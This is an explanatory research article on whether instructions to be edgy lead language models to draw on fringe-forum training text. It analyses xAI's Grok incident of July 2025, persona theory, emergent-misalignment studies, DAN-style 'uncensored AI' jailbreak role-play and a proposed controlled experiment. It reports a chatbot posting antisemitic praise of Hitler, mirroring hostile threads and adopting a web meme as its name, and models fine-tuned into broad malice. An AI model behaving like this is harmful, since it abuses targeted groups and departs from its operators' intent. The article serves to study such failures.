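# Does telling a language model to be edgy draw on fringe-forum text from its training data?

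## What the question means and what would answer it

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An edgy instruction tells the model to be provocative, politically incorrect or distrustful of mainstream sources, without naming a community to imitate. The replies sometimes sound like posts from a fringe forum, a lightly moderated online community known for extremist or abusive talk, such as 4chan's /pol/ board, Gab or Stormfront. This happened in July 2025 with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Developers train language models on enormous collections of web text, some of it from such forums, so an edgy instruction may make the model draw on that text. No published study seems to have tested this whole explanation on a single model, though several have tested parts of it.

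Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Many developers end pretraining with midtraining, which uses a smaller, selected mix of data. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. If given the first half of a news article, it writes the second half. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example dialogues, preferences or rewards. After that, a developer or operator can direct the assistant with a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message.

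In an invented example, a user asks an assistant why eggs have become expensive. Under a plain system prompt, the assistant replies that bird flu killed many laying hens, that supply fell, and that prices should ease as farmers rebuild their flocks. The operator then adds one line telling the model to be politically incorrect and not to trust the media. The assistant now answers the same question with "lol, 'bird flu'. Sure. Four companies own the hens and the news reads out their press release. Stay asleep."

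In the egg reply, both the register and the claim about who is to blame changed. Register is the vocabulary, grammar, formatting and tone typical of a community or situation, here the mock quotation marks, clipped sentences and parting jibe. Plenty of people other than forum posters talk like that. An economist could make the same claim about blame in the register of a journal article. The persona may also have changed, meaning the consistent set of traits, values and style that a model can express as if it were one speaker. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, point out that somebody can write formally at work and casually with friends and keep the same persona, because their values don't change. So the egg reply might come from a different character, or from the usual assistant using a different register.

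### Three claims inside the word "activated"

Every training document adjusts the same shared set of parameters, and the features the model learns from these documents overlap. The model does not keep forum text in a separate region that a prompt could switch on, so it is wrong, taken literally, to say that the instruction to be edgy "activated" the forum data.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, demonstrate the overlap in a tiny network. They trained it on data with twelve distinct features, each of which it represents as a direction $v_i$ in a four-dimensional internal state. They measure a feature's entanglement as the largest value of $|v_i \cdot v_j|$ over all the other features, which is 0 if its direction is perpendicular to every other and 1 if it shares a line with one of them. Twelve directions cannot all be perpendicular in four dimensions.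 With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the most entangled feature must score at least $\sqrt{(N-M)/((N-1)M)}$, which is 0.43 here, and the typical score in the trained network was around 0.8. Features with little training data were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added data for them. A real language model has the same problem with far more features, so a direction that responds to forum abuse may well respond to other things too.

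What remains of "activated" is three claims that one can test:

- Resemblance: the edgy reply looks more like fringe-forum text than the plain reply does, and not merely more like rude text in general.
- Internal overlap: the instruction raises the activity of internal features that also respond to forum text.
- Dependence: the reply would have been different if the forum documents had been absent from training.

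Dependence needs the most care, because the question concerns the effect of the instruction and not just how rude the model is overall. Let $T(D, e)$ be the average forum-likeness of replies from a model trained on corpus $D$ under the edgy instruction, and $T(D, n)$ the same under a neutral one. Let $F$ be the forum documents. The quantity of interest is then

$$\Delta = [T(D,e) - T(D,n)] - [T(D \setminus F,e) - T(D \setminus F,n)].$$

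Suppose, for illustration, that the instruction raises the score from 5 to 60 in the full model and from 3 to 40 in a model trained without the forum text. The increases are 55 and 37 points, so $\Delta$ is 18. In this example, forum text contributes to the effect, but about two thirds of the effect remains without it.

A model can write a reply that resembles forum text without using the internal features that respond to such text. If a user pastes in an abusive thread and the model repeats its phrases, the reply will resemble forum text, but the model may be relying on features that handle copying. A sarcastic reply may likewise come from features that respond to film reviews and hardly at all to forum posts.

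Even if an instruction to be edgy and fringe-forum text activate the same features inside the model, the edgy behavior may not depend on the forum text. The model may have learned those features from other data that resembles forum posts. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched for web documents that activate particular features. They state explicitly that a strong response does not establish that those documents helped the model learn the feature.

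Li and colleagues came closest to testing dependence directly. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a cleaned web crawl with varying amounts of 4chan added, had the models continue test passages, and scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. On passages from ToxiGen, a collection of benign and hostile statements about demographic groups, the model with no 4chan scored 41.40 and the model with 10 percent 4chan scored 49.50. On a second set, fragments chosen to provoke toxic completions, the scores were 31.15 and 46.08. Adding 4chan text raised toxicity, but the model trained without it still produced a good deal. Some of that is probably the model continuing hostile passages in kind, and even a cleaned crawl contains rude text. The experiment also didn't tell the models to be edgy, so it doesn't measure $\Delta$.

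$\Delta$ can also be near zero even if forum text shaped the model that developers released. If forum text and some other body of text are each enough to teach a model the same manner, removing only one of them changes almost nothing. A null result would therefore show only that forum text was not necessary.

### Five places the language could come from

Some training data probably contains the kind of material that the forum explanation requires. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) estimated a lower bound on the extremist content of Dolma, the open corpus used to train the OLMo models, in *Beyond the pale*. They concluded that Dolma probably includes hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech, some of which call directly for violence. But these documents are not necessarily forum posts, and their presence in the corpus does not mean that an edgy reply depends on them.

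The first competing explanation is that the model draws on fictional villains and satire. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why OpenAI's GPT-4o becomes broadly malicious after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of bad examples, which is called emergent misalignment. The feature with the most control over this effect, which they named "toxic persona", responded most strongly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. When they turned it up, GPT-4o answered in the style of a comically evil character. Other influential features tracked satirical bad advice, sarcastic fan fiction and scathing reviews. Vetter and colleagues studied four open models and a million web documents, and found that the top documents for their features came mostly from blogs and opinion posts on political or moral topics, and from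 fan pages about fictional characters.

This doesn't rule out the forums as a source. Both teams were looking for the features behind emergent misalignment, and neither told its models to be edgy. Vetter and colleagues also sampled their million documents evenly across 24 broad topics, a method poorly suited to finding text from /pol/.

Stock "uncensored AI" role-play is a different kind of fiction. Users have long shared prompts that tell a chatbot to play an AI without rules. The best known is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Wang and colleagues found that their toxic persona feature activated strongly on prompts of this type. When they rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, the models' written reasoning sometimes included "DAN", "AntiGPT" or an "edgy persona". The strongest feature that Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, activates on attempts to put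 an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. An edgy system prompt also looks much more like a DAN prompt than like the opening of a forum thread, so this explanation is hard to dismiss.

The language may also come from text in the model's context. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of Grok's public conversations on X, found toxicity in only 0.09 percent of replies, but noted that Grok sometimes matched the hostile tone of users who wrote with slang and profanity. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models played social media users, and toxicity emerged when the prompt included the user's own past comments. Nearly all the models tended to write replies that scored above the median toxicity of the comments they had been given, so a reply can be nastier than the conversation around it and still be imitation. The blogger Goedecke notes in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok* that search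 results can have the same effect, since a model that looks itself up and finds reports of its own extremist outbursts may act accordingly.

The last possible source is post-training data. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) is about models that write rebuttals to toxic messages. When the fine-tuning data for one configuration included Reddit replies, 13.3 percent of its output was toxic, against 0.8 percent without them, so fine-tuning data can make a model more toxic without coming from a fringe forum. Goedecke, guessing from outside xAI, attributed the worst of Grok's posts to post-training because they seemed to him too extreme for a system prompt to produce.

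The five explanations overlap (for example, people post DAN prompts on forums), and they can all be partly true. They still lead to different predictions, which are listed below and are inferences from each explanation, not experimental results.

| Source of the language | What edgy replies should contain | What should weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fringe-forum posts | Slang, formatting habits, in-group nicknames and obsessions particular to certain boards | Removing forum documents before training |
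| Fictional villains and satire | Theatrical menace, irony, mock advice; little board-specific slang | Removing fiction and satire; removing forums should do little |
| "Uncensored AI" role-play | Announcements of freedom from rules, filters or developers | Training on text from before chatbots became popular in late 2022 |
| Imitation of the conversation or search results | Words and opinions traceable to the thread or the retrieved pages | A single fresh question with search turned off |
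| Post-training data | Phrases and attitudes common in the example dialogues or favoured by the rewards | Using the base model, or the same base model with different post-training |

A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how rude, hateful or abusive a text is. It cannot separate the five by itself, because plain rudeness appears in every row.

### Many characters, one of them selected

Three of these explanations (forums, fiction and role-play) are versions of a broader idea, that a base model learns in pretraining to continue text in the voices of many characters. It learns this because modelling who is talking helps it predict the next line of a speech, a quarrel or a novel. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the idea its current name in *The Persona Selection Model*, but do not claim to have originated it. Their earlier sources include the pseudonymous writer janus, whose 2022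 account of language models as simulators is usually credited as the origin of the idea.

*The Persona Selection Model* proposes that pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas drawn from real people, fictional characters and AI systems. In this account, each example dialogue in post-training works like evidence, raising the weight of the characters who would have replied that way and lowering the weight of the others. Most of the weight ends up on a helpful character called the Assistant. The result is still a distribution, and the paper states that information supplied at runtime conditions it further. An instruction to be edgy is one example of such information.

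After an instruction $i$, the weight on a character $c$ is proportional to $P(c) \times P(i \mid c)$, where $P(c)$ is the weight that post-training left on $c$ and $P(i \mid c)$ is how well the instruction fits a text in which $c$ is about to speak. Suppose, for illustration, that post-training leaves 97 percent on a careful assistant, 2 percent on a sarcastic comedian and 1 percent on a forum poster, and that the instruction fits them with likelihoods of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.4. The new weights are about 49, 30 and 20 percent, so the forum poster's weight has risen about twentyfold with no mention of a forum in the instruction.

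This is a picture, not a description of the computation. Marks and colleagues themselves think the evidence doesn't fully support the strict version, in which fine-tuning is only conditioning. The part about pretraining has some direct support. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed internal directions for traits such as "evil" through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and found that they emerge early and stay stable.

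The model mainly predicts that an edgy instruction should change several traits together. If the instruction shifts weight to a different character, it brings in that character's opinions as well as the tone, so a language model told only to be rude about egg prices might also start voicing conspiracy theories.

Models trained on insecure code turn broadly malicious, but not if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because then the behaviour is no longer evidence of bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Their example concerns training, so extending it to prompting is an inference, but an assistant that is edgy on request may likewise just be complying, with its other traits unchanged. The persona selection model is compatible with those traits changing or staying the same, so only an experiment can show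 which happens.

It also doesn't show which documents supplied the character. In the arithmetic above, the comedian ranks above the forum poster because of made-up numbers. Minder and colleagues describe the post-trained assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers. If edgy characters are patchworks too, they may draw on both forums and fiction, and the useful question is how much they draw on each.

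### The order of work

Researchers first write the prompts, because every later measurement compares an edgy instruction with three controls: a neutral instruction, a request for sarcasm alone, and a fresh conversation with no search results. They then check whether the training data contains forum text. If it doesn't, the replies can't depend on it. If the developer keeps the training data secret, researchers have to study a proxy corpus, which is an open body of text, instead. They then test resemblance by scoring the replies against forum text and against other rude text, and test internal overlap by looking inside the model.

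The next step is tracing, which uses data attribution methods to estimate which training documents a behaviour depends on. These methods can identify candidates without retraining the model. The final step is to intervene on the data, either by filtering (removing or masking the forum text) or by counter-conditioning, which keeps the text but labels it, answers it or penalises its effect so that the model does not adopt it as its own voice. Of these steps, only training matched models with and without the forum text, and giving both the same prompts, measures $\Delta$ directly. It comes last because it needs the most computing. Vetter and colleagues did not run the equivalent test because it exceeded their computing budget. The test is feasible on a small scale, since Li and colleagues trained each of their one-billion-parameter models within twelve hours on 16 graphics processors.

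## The Grok incident and how to run the prompt test with controls

The Grok incident of July 2025 is the best-known case in which an instruction to be edgy seemed to make a model write like users of an extremist forum. It was an uncontrolled experiment, because several things changed within a few days and nobody outside xAI could reverse them one at a time.

Grok has an account on the social network X and replies publicly when users tag it in a thread. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to PolitiFact, xAI updated the published prompt over the weekend of 4 July. It added instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which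 are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprovoked, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused the replies that evening and deleted the "politically incorrect" line.

Many people took the deletion as a confession, but xAI blamed different instructions. Its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, traced the problem to an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The update brought back a set of old instructions and was live for about 16 hours. xAI's staff then ran ablations, meaning that they took instructions out and looked at what changed, and named three "operative lines":

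- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

The line about offending people means roughly the same as the published line about politically incorrect claims, but is worded differently. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated the public repository of those prompts by hand, so outsiders who tried to explain the incident from it were probably reading the wrong prompt.

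The line about tone tells the model to imitate whatever it is replying to, not to be edgy. According to xAI, it made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread even when they were hateful. Under the same instruction, a polite thread should produce a polite reply.

xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in the copy of its statement on the web page *Groks instructies*. If so, the parameters that produced ordinary replies on 7 July also produced the antisemitic ones on 8 July. The model could already write such things, and the prompt and the threads were enough to bring them out. This leaves open where the model learned to write them.

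Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. That fits the line about tone, but it doesn't explain the unprovoked replies. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, said Musk was partly right. Messing thought a change in training was a more likely cause than the deleted system prompt, particularly because the prompt did not explicitly forbid the model to say what Nazis would say. Goedecke, the blogger who suspected post-training, had similar doubts.

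Messing was talking about the deleted line, before xAI had named the other three. His doubts therefore count mostly against the popular explanation, that one published sentence caused the whole incident. The timing also counts against it, since the published line had been in place for at least a day before the update that xAI blamed. xAI's own explanation is harder to assess because the company had an interest in clearing its model and its statement included no numbers from the ablations.

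### What else could have produced the posts

Even if xAI named the right lines, the incident can't show how much each of them contributed, or how much came from other sources.

Hostile threads are the most obvious confound. Once the first screenshots spread, people had a reason to provoke Grok, so users' questions probably changed along with Grok's instructions. The screenshots also don't show what share of Grok's replies on 8 July were hateful, so we can't use them to compare that day with the day before.

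A model can imitate text that didn't come from a forum. "MechaHitler", the most quoted word from the incident, is the name of a villain in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. Grok may have picked it up from forum jokes about the game or from game reviews, or a user may have typed it first.

Web search adds the feedback loop that Goedecke described. xAI's newer model, Grok 4, had no surname. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the meme about itself and answered "MechaHitler". xAI then added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity (Willison, 2025).

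Training is another possible cause. In June 2025 Musk had asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok. The Verge report *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* quotes the condition that they be "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". It is not publicly known whether xAI trained on the replies. xAI does train Grok on posts from X, and Engadget raised the possibility that those posts had become more hateful as moderation loosened. Messing agreed that this could happen but said that nobody can tell without seeing the data. A gradual change in the data would also be an odd explanation for a change in Grok that came overnight.

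### What happened to the line, and to Grok

The "politically incorrect" line remained in use after the incident. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Two days later, The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that the new model's prompt allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, although xAI had just removed that permission from Grok 3. On 15 July, xAI changed the Grok 4 prompt because of the surname problem and because the model kept looking up Musk's opinions. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reported that the line was still in the published prompt after those fixes.

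The line that outsiders had blamed stayed in a newer model's prompt, and xAI traced that model's two acknowledged faults to web searches. This is some evidence that the line was not enough by itself to cause the outburst, but it isn't strong because the model had also changed.

The prompt changes seem to have moved Grok's opinions. The New York Times repeatedly asked Grok political questions, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. By 11 July, the answers had shifted to the right on more than half the questions, mainly on government and the economy, while answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. The Times scored opinions, so we can't tell from its test whether Grok also picked up a forum's vocabulary.

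One Grok prompt does name a forum. In August 2025, 404 Media reported that Grok's website had exposed the prompts behind its companion characters. In the prompt for a "crazy conspiracist", xAI told the model that it spends a lot of its time on 4chan. That character can be expected to sound like 4chan, because xAI asked for it. Similar language would be more surprising from a model told only to be edgy. The companion prompt is still a useful comparison, because it shows what a model produces when the request is explicit.

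*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) is the best evidence on Grok's more recent behaviour. In July 2026, Timoneda tested Grok 4.3 and five other systems in 7,500 scripted conversations, in which a simulated user revealed an opinion and then asked for the system's view. Grok condemned Nazism to every user, including those who had expressed sympathy for it, and scored 10 out of 10 each time. It was less firm on climate change, where its answers averaged 9.64 out of 10 (10 being the scientific consensus) for users who had revealed no opinion and 6.78 for strong sceptics. Roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics sided with them outright.

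These results come from Grok 4.3 through xAI's API, not the bot on X, and with no edgy system prompt. The default model no longer seems at risk of repeating the July 2025 incident when a user merely hints at Nazi sympathies. The audit didn't test how the model would respond to the three operative lines and a hostile thread.

### What controlled studies of prompts have found

Researchers have known since soon after ChatGPT's release that a system prompt can make a polite assistant abusive. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) assigned 90 personas to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, by telling it to copy each persona's style and words. They asked it to say something, usually something bad, about 123 entities such as countries, religions and professions. They sampled five replies for each pair of persona and entity, scored them with Perspective,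 Google's toxicity classifier, and kept the highest score.

On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity averaged 0.11 with no persona, 0.14 for "a normal person" and 0.62 for "a bad person". Dictator personas averaged 0.40 and businessperson personas 0.15. When the researchers asked for something toxic, the model complied with a probability of 0.13 without a persona and 0.96 as "a bad person".

The effect is large, but the model is now very old. The test also addressed a slightly different question, because "a bad person" is a more explicit request for bad behaviour than "be politically incorrect". Most of the questions invited an insult, and taking the worst of five replies raises every average.

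*How Far Will They Go?* (Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a wider range of prompts. The researchers had 31 open-weight models write social media posts expressing 90 political opinions, nine on each of ten topics, ranging from far left to far right. They repeated every experiment ten times. A judge model scored each post from 0 to 9 for how faithfully it expressed the requested opinion, and the researchers rescaled the average to between 0 and 1. The mean was already 0.853 under the plain prompt, and an extreme persona raised it by 0.058.

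Four of the other adversarial prompts lowered the average, by between 0.034 and 0.092. One of them cut the score of a large Qwen model by 0.381 but hardly affected a model from another family. So a more adversarial prompt doesn't reliably widen what a model will say, and a result from one model may not carry over to another. However, Ruiz and colleagues told the model which opinion to express, so their score measures compliance. The worry about edgy instructions is that a model will volunteer opinions nobody asked for.

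Two studies suggest that findings about emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that follows narrow fine-tuning, don't apply directly to prompting. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared three ways of making four open models malicious: fine-tuning them on insecure code, giving them an evil system prompt, and showing them eight examples of evil replies. They ran each version on 2,000 ordinary user prompts, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for evilness. They also measured the distance between each prompt and the insecure-code data in the original model's internal activations.

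| Method | Mean evilness | Average correlation between distance and evilness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.68 | −0.745 |
| Evil system prompt | 49.94 | −0.082 |
| Eight evil examples | 17.46 | +0.429 |

The fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts that resembled their training data. The system prompt produced more evil behavior overall, but with no consistent relationship to that resemblance. The correlation averaged −0.082, but it was −0.663 in one model and +0.693 in another. There is little reason to expect a prompted model's behavior to depend on how close a question is to data the model never trained on. The comparison does show that a model told to be evil and a model fine-tuned into misbehaving go wrong on different questions.

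Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, reached a similar conclusion with a questionnaire about moral values. Assistants that role-played toxic characters gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the versions fine-tuned on insecure code, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to nearly everything, including care and fairness. The internal features behind emergent misalignment may still play a part when a model is told to be edgy, but confirming that would require checking for them under the edgy prompt itself.

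### A design that separates the causes

A factorial design tests every combination of several factors, which shows the effect of each factor and whether one changes the effect of another. The method is well established in political audits. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) tested every combination of seven models, 13 prompt conditions and 70 questions ten times, for 63,700 responses. In the prompt test, the main factor would be the instruction, with six versions. The wordings below are illustrative.

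| Instruction | Wording | What a comparison with the edgy instruction isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Answer the question." | The whole effect of the edgy instruction |
| Rude | "Be rude to the user." | What goes beyond ordinary rudeness |
| Sarcastic | "Answer sarcastically." | What goes beyond irony |
| Contrarian but civil | "Doubt mainstream sources, and stay polite." | What goes beyond distrust |
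| Edgy | "Be politically incorrect and don't trust the media." | |
| Forum-named | "Write like a regular on 4chan." | How far the edgy reply falls short of deliberate imitation |

The test measures the share of replies that a register classifier labels as forum-like, because a toxicity score would also rise when the model is told to be rude.

The rude and contrarian instructions each contain about half of the edgy one, so a further check is whether the edgy instruction's effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of replies are forum-like under the neutral instruction, 4 percent under the rude one and 3 percent under the contrarian one. If those increases of 2 points and 1 point simply added up, the edgy instruction would produce about 5 percent. If it produced 8 percent, the extra 3 points would come from combining rudeness and distrust, as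 one would expect if the two together point to a particular kind of speaker.

The instruction that names the forum tests whether the setup can produce and detect forum language at all. If it produces no forum language, then the model can't write it, post-training suppresses it, or the classifier misses it, and a low score under the edgy instruction would mean very little.

Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's replies. Li, Dai and colleagues asked their misaligned models eight questions with random tokens appended, which left the meaning of each question nearly unchanged. The evilness of the replies to a single question typically varied by between 51.5 and 74.1 points out of 100, depending on the model. Those models were unusually unstable, but others are probably sensitive to wording too. Each instruction therefore needs several paraphrases of about the same length, or the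 experiment may measure the effect of one odd sentence. The experiment should also compare the neutral instruction with no instruction at all. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a prompt to be a centrist left the models close to their default answers, as a neutral control should.

The remaining factors have two levels each:

- Questions are political or non-political. A political question may call up forum language through its subject alone. If the edgy instruction also brings in board slang when the user asks how to descale a kettle, the instruction is responsible.
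- Context is clean or hostile. The model answers the same question either in a fresh conversation or after a fixed thread of abusive posts. A careful version adds a civil thread of equal length, since a long context can change replies whatever its tone.
- The model is the base model or its post-trained version. Forum-like replies from the base model would show that post-training data isn't needed to produce them.

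Timoneda's audit also included a non-political topic, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six systems moved towards the user's opinion on pizza, including one that refused every question about abortion. Their restraint on politics was therefore selective. A model that stays civil about immigration when told to be edgy may likewise be uncivil about a neutral topic such as kettles, and a test with only political questions would miss this.

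Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so researchers can place the instruction in a short document instead. For example, the document could introduce a columnist as politically incorrect, then give the question and the start of the columnist's answer. Because the assistant gets a different format, it makes more sense to compare the rise from the neutral to the edgy prompt in each model than to compare the raw levels.

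Researchers need to keep search off throughout the test, fix the model version and save every transcript. Timoneda could compare two releases of Grok only because he had saved conversations with Grok 3, which users can no longer query. Researchers can avoid that problem by using open-weight models.

Crossing context with instruction is what the Grok incident lacked. Let $p$ be the share of forum-like replies. The interaction is

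$$I = [p(\text{edgy, hostile}) - p(\text{neutral, hostile})] - [p(\text{edgy, clean}) - p(\text{neutral, clean})].$$

Suppose the edgy instruction raises the share from 2 to 4 percent in a clean context and from 6 to 20 percent in a hostile one. The increases are 2 and 14 points, so $I$ is 12 points. Most of the increase in the hostile context would then come from the combination of the instruction and the thread, which is roughly what xAI described. If the increase were about the same in both contexts, the instruction would be the main cause, and xAI's emphasis on the thread would look mistaken. A full reconstruction would also test the prompt with and without the line about tone. Only xAI can do that with the July 2025 model, but anyone can do it with an open model.

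### How many replies the test needs

Six instructions, two kinds of question, two contexts and two model stages make 48 combinations, or cells. The number of replies needed in each depends on how rare forum-like language is and how small a change the researchers want to detect.

Suppose that 2 percent of replies are forum-like under the neutral instruction, and the test should detect a rise to 8 percent. The usual standards are 5 percent significance, which is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With $p_1 = 0.02$, $p_2 = 0.08$ and their average $\bar p = 0.05$, the number of independent replies per arm is

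$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 206.$$

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance and power.

Replies to the same question are not independent, though. If a question about vaccines gets one conspiratorial answer, the next nine answers to it are more likely to be conspiratorial too. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is 0 if replies to the same question are no more alike than replies to different questions, and 1 if they always agree. Collecting $m$ replies per question multiplies the required number of replies by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For ten replies per question and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, which gives about 577 replies, rounded up to 580 to fill 58 questions.

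Adding questions therefore helps more than adding repeats. With two replies per question, the factor falls to 1.2, and 248 replies to 124 questions would be as informative as 580 replies to 58. Repeats are still useful because they show how much the model's replies to the same question vary. The estimate of 580 is also somewhat conservative if every instruction gets the same questions, because some of the differences between questions then cancel out.

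At 580 replies per cell, the whole design takes 27,840 replies, fewer than half as many as the 63,700 in the audit of political axes. Comparing the edgy instruction with each of the other five gives five chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction is a significance level of 1 percent for each comparison, which raises the requirement to about 307 independent replies per cell, or 860 with ten per question. Detecting an interaction of 6 points takes at least twice as many replies per cell as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because the estimate combines the noise of four cells instead of two.

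A test of this size can't rule out forum-like replies that are rare but still common enough to cause a scandal. If none of 580 independent replies is forum-like, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5 percent. At that rate, a hypothetical bot that posts 100,000 replies a day would post about 500 forum-like ones.

### How refusals and judge models distort the results

Researchers have to decide how to count refusals, which look like harmless replies. For example, a model might answer 90 percent of questions under the neutral instruction, with 2 percent of those answers forum-like. Under the edgy instruction, it might answer only 40 percent, with 8 percent of those answers forum-like. If the researchers leave out refusals, the forum-like share rises from 2 to 8 percent. If they count refusals as clean replies, it rises from 1.8 to 3.2 percent. The first calculation measures how often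 the model's answers are forum-like, and the second measures how often a user is likely to see forum-like language. Both are worth reporting, along with the refusal rate.

Published studies score refusals differently. Ruiz and colleagues gave a refusal a 0, the same as an off-topic post, because neither would help a propagandist. *POW* (2025) sorts views into those a model will espouse, those on which it stays neutral and those it refuses to endorse. Timoneda treated refusal as a separate outcome. When he scored refusals at the midpoint of the abortion scale, Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 had similar averages, 5.10 and 4.72. But among the answers that took a position, Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with liberals and still agreed with conservatives.

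Leaving refusals out can also bias the results, because models don't refuse at random. An edgy instruction may make a model refuse the very questions that would have drawn its worst replies. Timoneda checked how much the missing answers could matter by filling them in with the most extreme values. For GPT-5.5, which rarely refused, the estimated tendency to agree with the user on abortion was 0.79 and could have been anywhere from 0.32 to 1.08. For Grok 4.3, which refused 85 percent of the time, the estimate was 0.73 but the range ran from −2.27 to 2.56, so the tendency could have been to agree or to disagree.

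Researchers usually have another language model score the thousands of replies, which introduces a different kind of error because its scores match human scores only moderately well. Li, Dai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.601 between their judge model and human annotators on 200 replies. Timoneda's two judge models, from different developers, classified 93.9 percent of the answers the same way, and their scores had a correlation of 0.923, but their correlation with a human coder was only 0.74. Two judge models can evidently make the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't replace checking against human scores. Human annotators also disagree with each other. In the study by Ruiz and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

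Random errors by the judge make a real effect harder to detect. If a judge catches 80 percent of forum-like replies and wrongly flags 3 percent of the others (again for illustration), a true rise from 2 to 8 percent is measured as a rise from about 4.5 to 9.2 percent. The number of independent replies needed to detect the rise goes from 206 to about 470.

Errors that depend on the instruction are worse, because they can make an effect appear where there is none. A judge might flag 3 percent of plain replies and 9 percent of sarcastic ones because it mistakes sarcasm for forum talk. An edgy instruction that made the model more sarcastic would then seem to add 6 points of forum language without adding any. Collecting more replies would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias. The judge should see each reply without the instruction that produced it, and people should label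 a sample from every arm so that researchers can estimate the judge's error rates for each instruction separately.

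## Finding out whether fringe-forum text is in the training data

After a prompt test finds forum-like replies, the next step is to check whether the training data contained forum text. Anyone with enough storage can search an open corpus for it.

To audit the training data, researchers list the forums' web domains and the archives that copy them, count the documents and tokens from each, classify a random sample of the whole corpus, and search for phrases distinctive of the forums. The first two steps take little effort but find only text from the listed sources, while the last two can find forum language that appears elsewhere.

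### Listing domains and counting their tokens

Searching the training data for the forums' own addresses isn't enough. 4chan deletes threads once they go quiet, so a crawler captures only what is live when it visits, but copies kept elsewhere last longer. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) preserves 134.5 million /pol/ posts that 4chan has deleted. *FASCIST-O-METER* (2025), a project to detect neo-fascist language, used two collections from the data-sharing site Kaggle: more than 10 million Stormfront posts and the leaked database of a forum called Iron March. A general web crawl probably wouldn't pick up bulk downloads like these, but a developer can add one deliberately, as Li and colleagues did with 4chan.

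The best-known count is from The Washington Post (2023), which worked with the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit lab behind OLMo. The Post ranked about 10 million websites by how many tokens each contributed to C4, Google's cleaned version of an April 2019 web crawl. Google and Meta both trained models on C4. Stormfront ranked 27,505th, the harassment forum Kiwi Farms 378,986th and 4chan.org 4,339,889th. Breitbart, a right-wing news site, ranked 159th.

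A site's rank doesn't show how much text it supplied, but Willison (2023) reports both for his own blog, which ranked 106,649th with 189,767 tokens, or about 0.0001 percent of the total. Stormfront therefore supplied more text than the blog, and Kiwi Farms and 4chan.org supplied less. 4chan's rank is uncertain. Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds* reported the same analysis but put 4chan 484,297th, which is also below the blog. The two ranks may belong to different addresses, because the Post merged the mobile and foreign-language versions of each site but kept some other subdomains separate, and 4chan's threads are on a subdomain.

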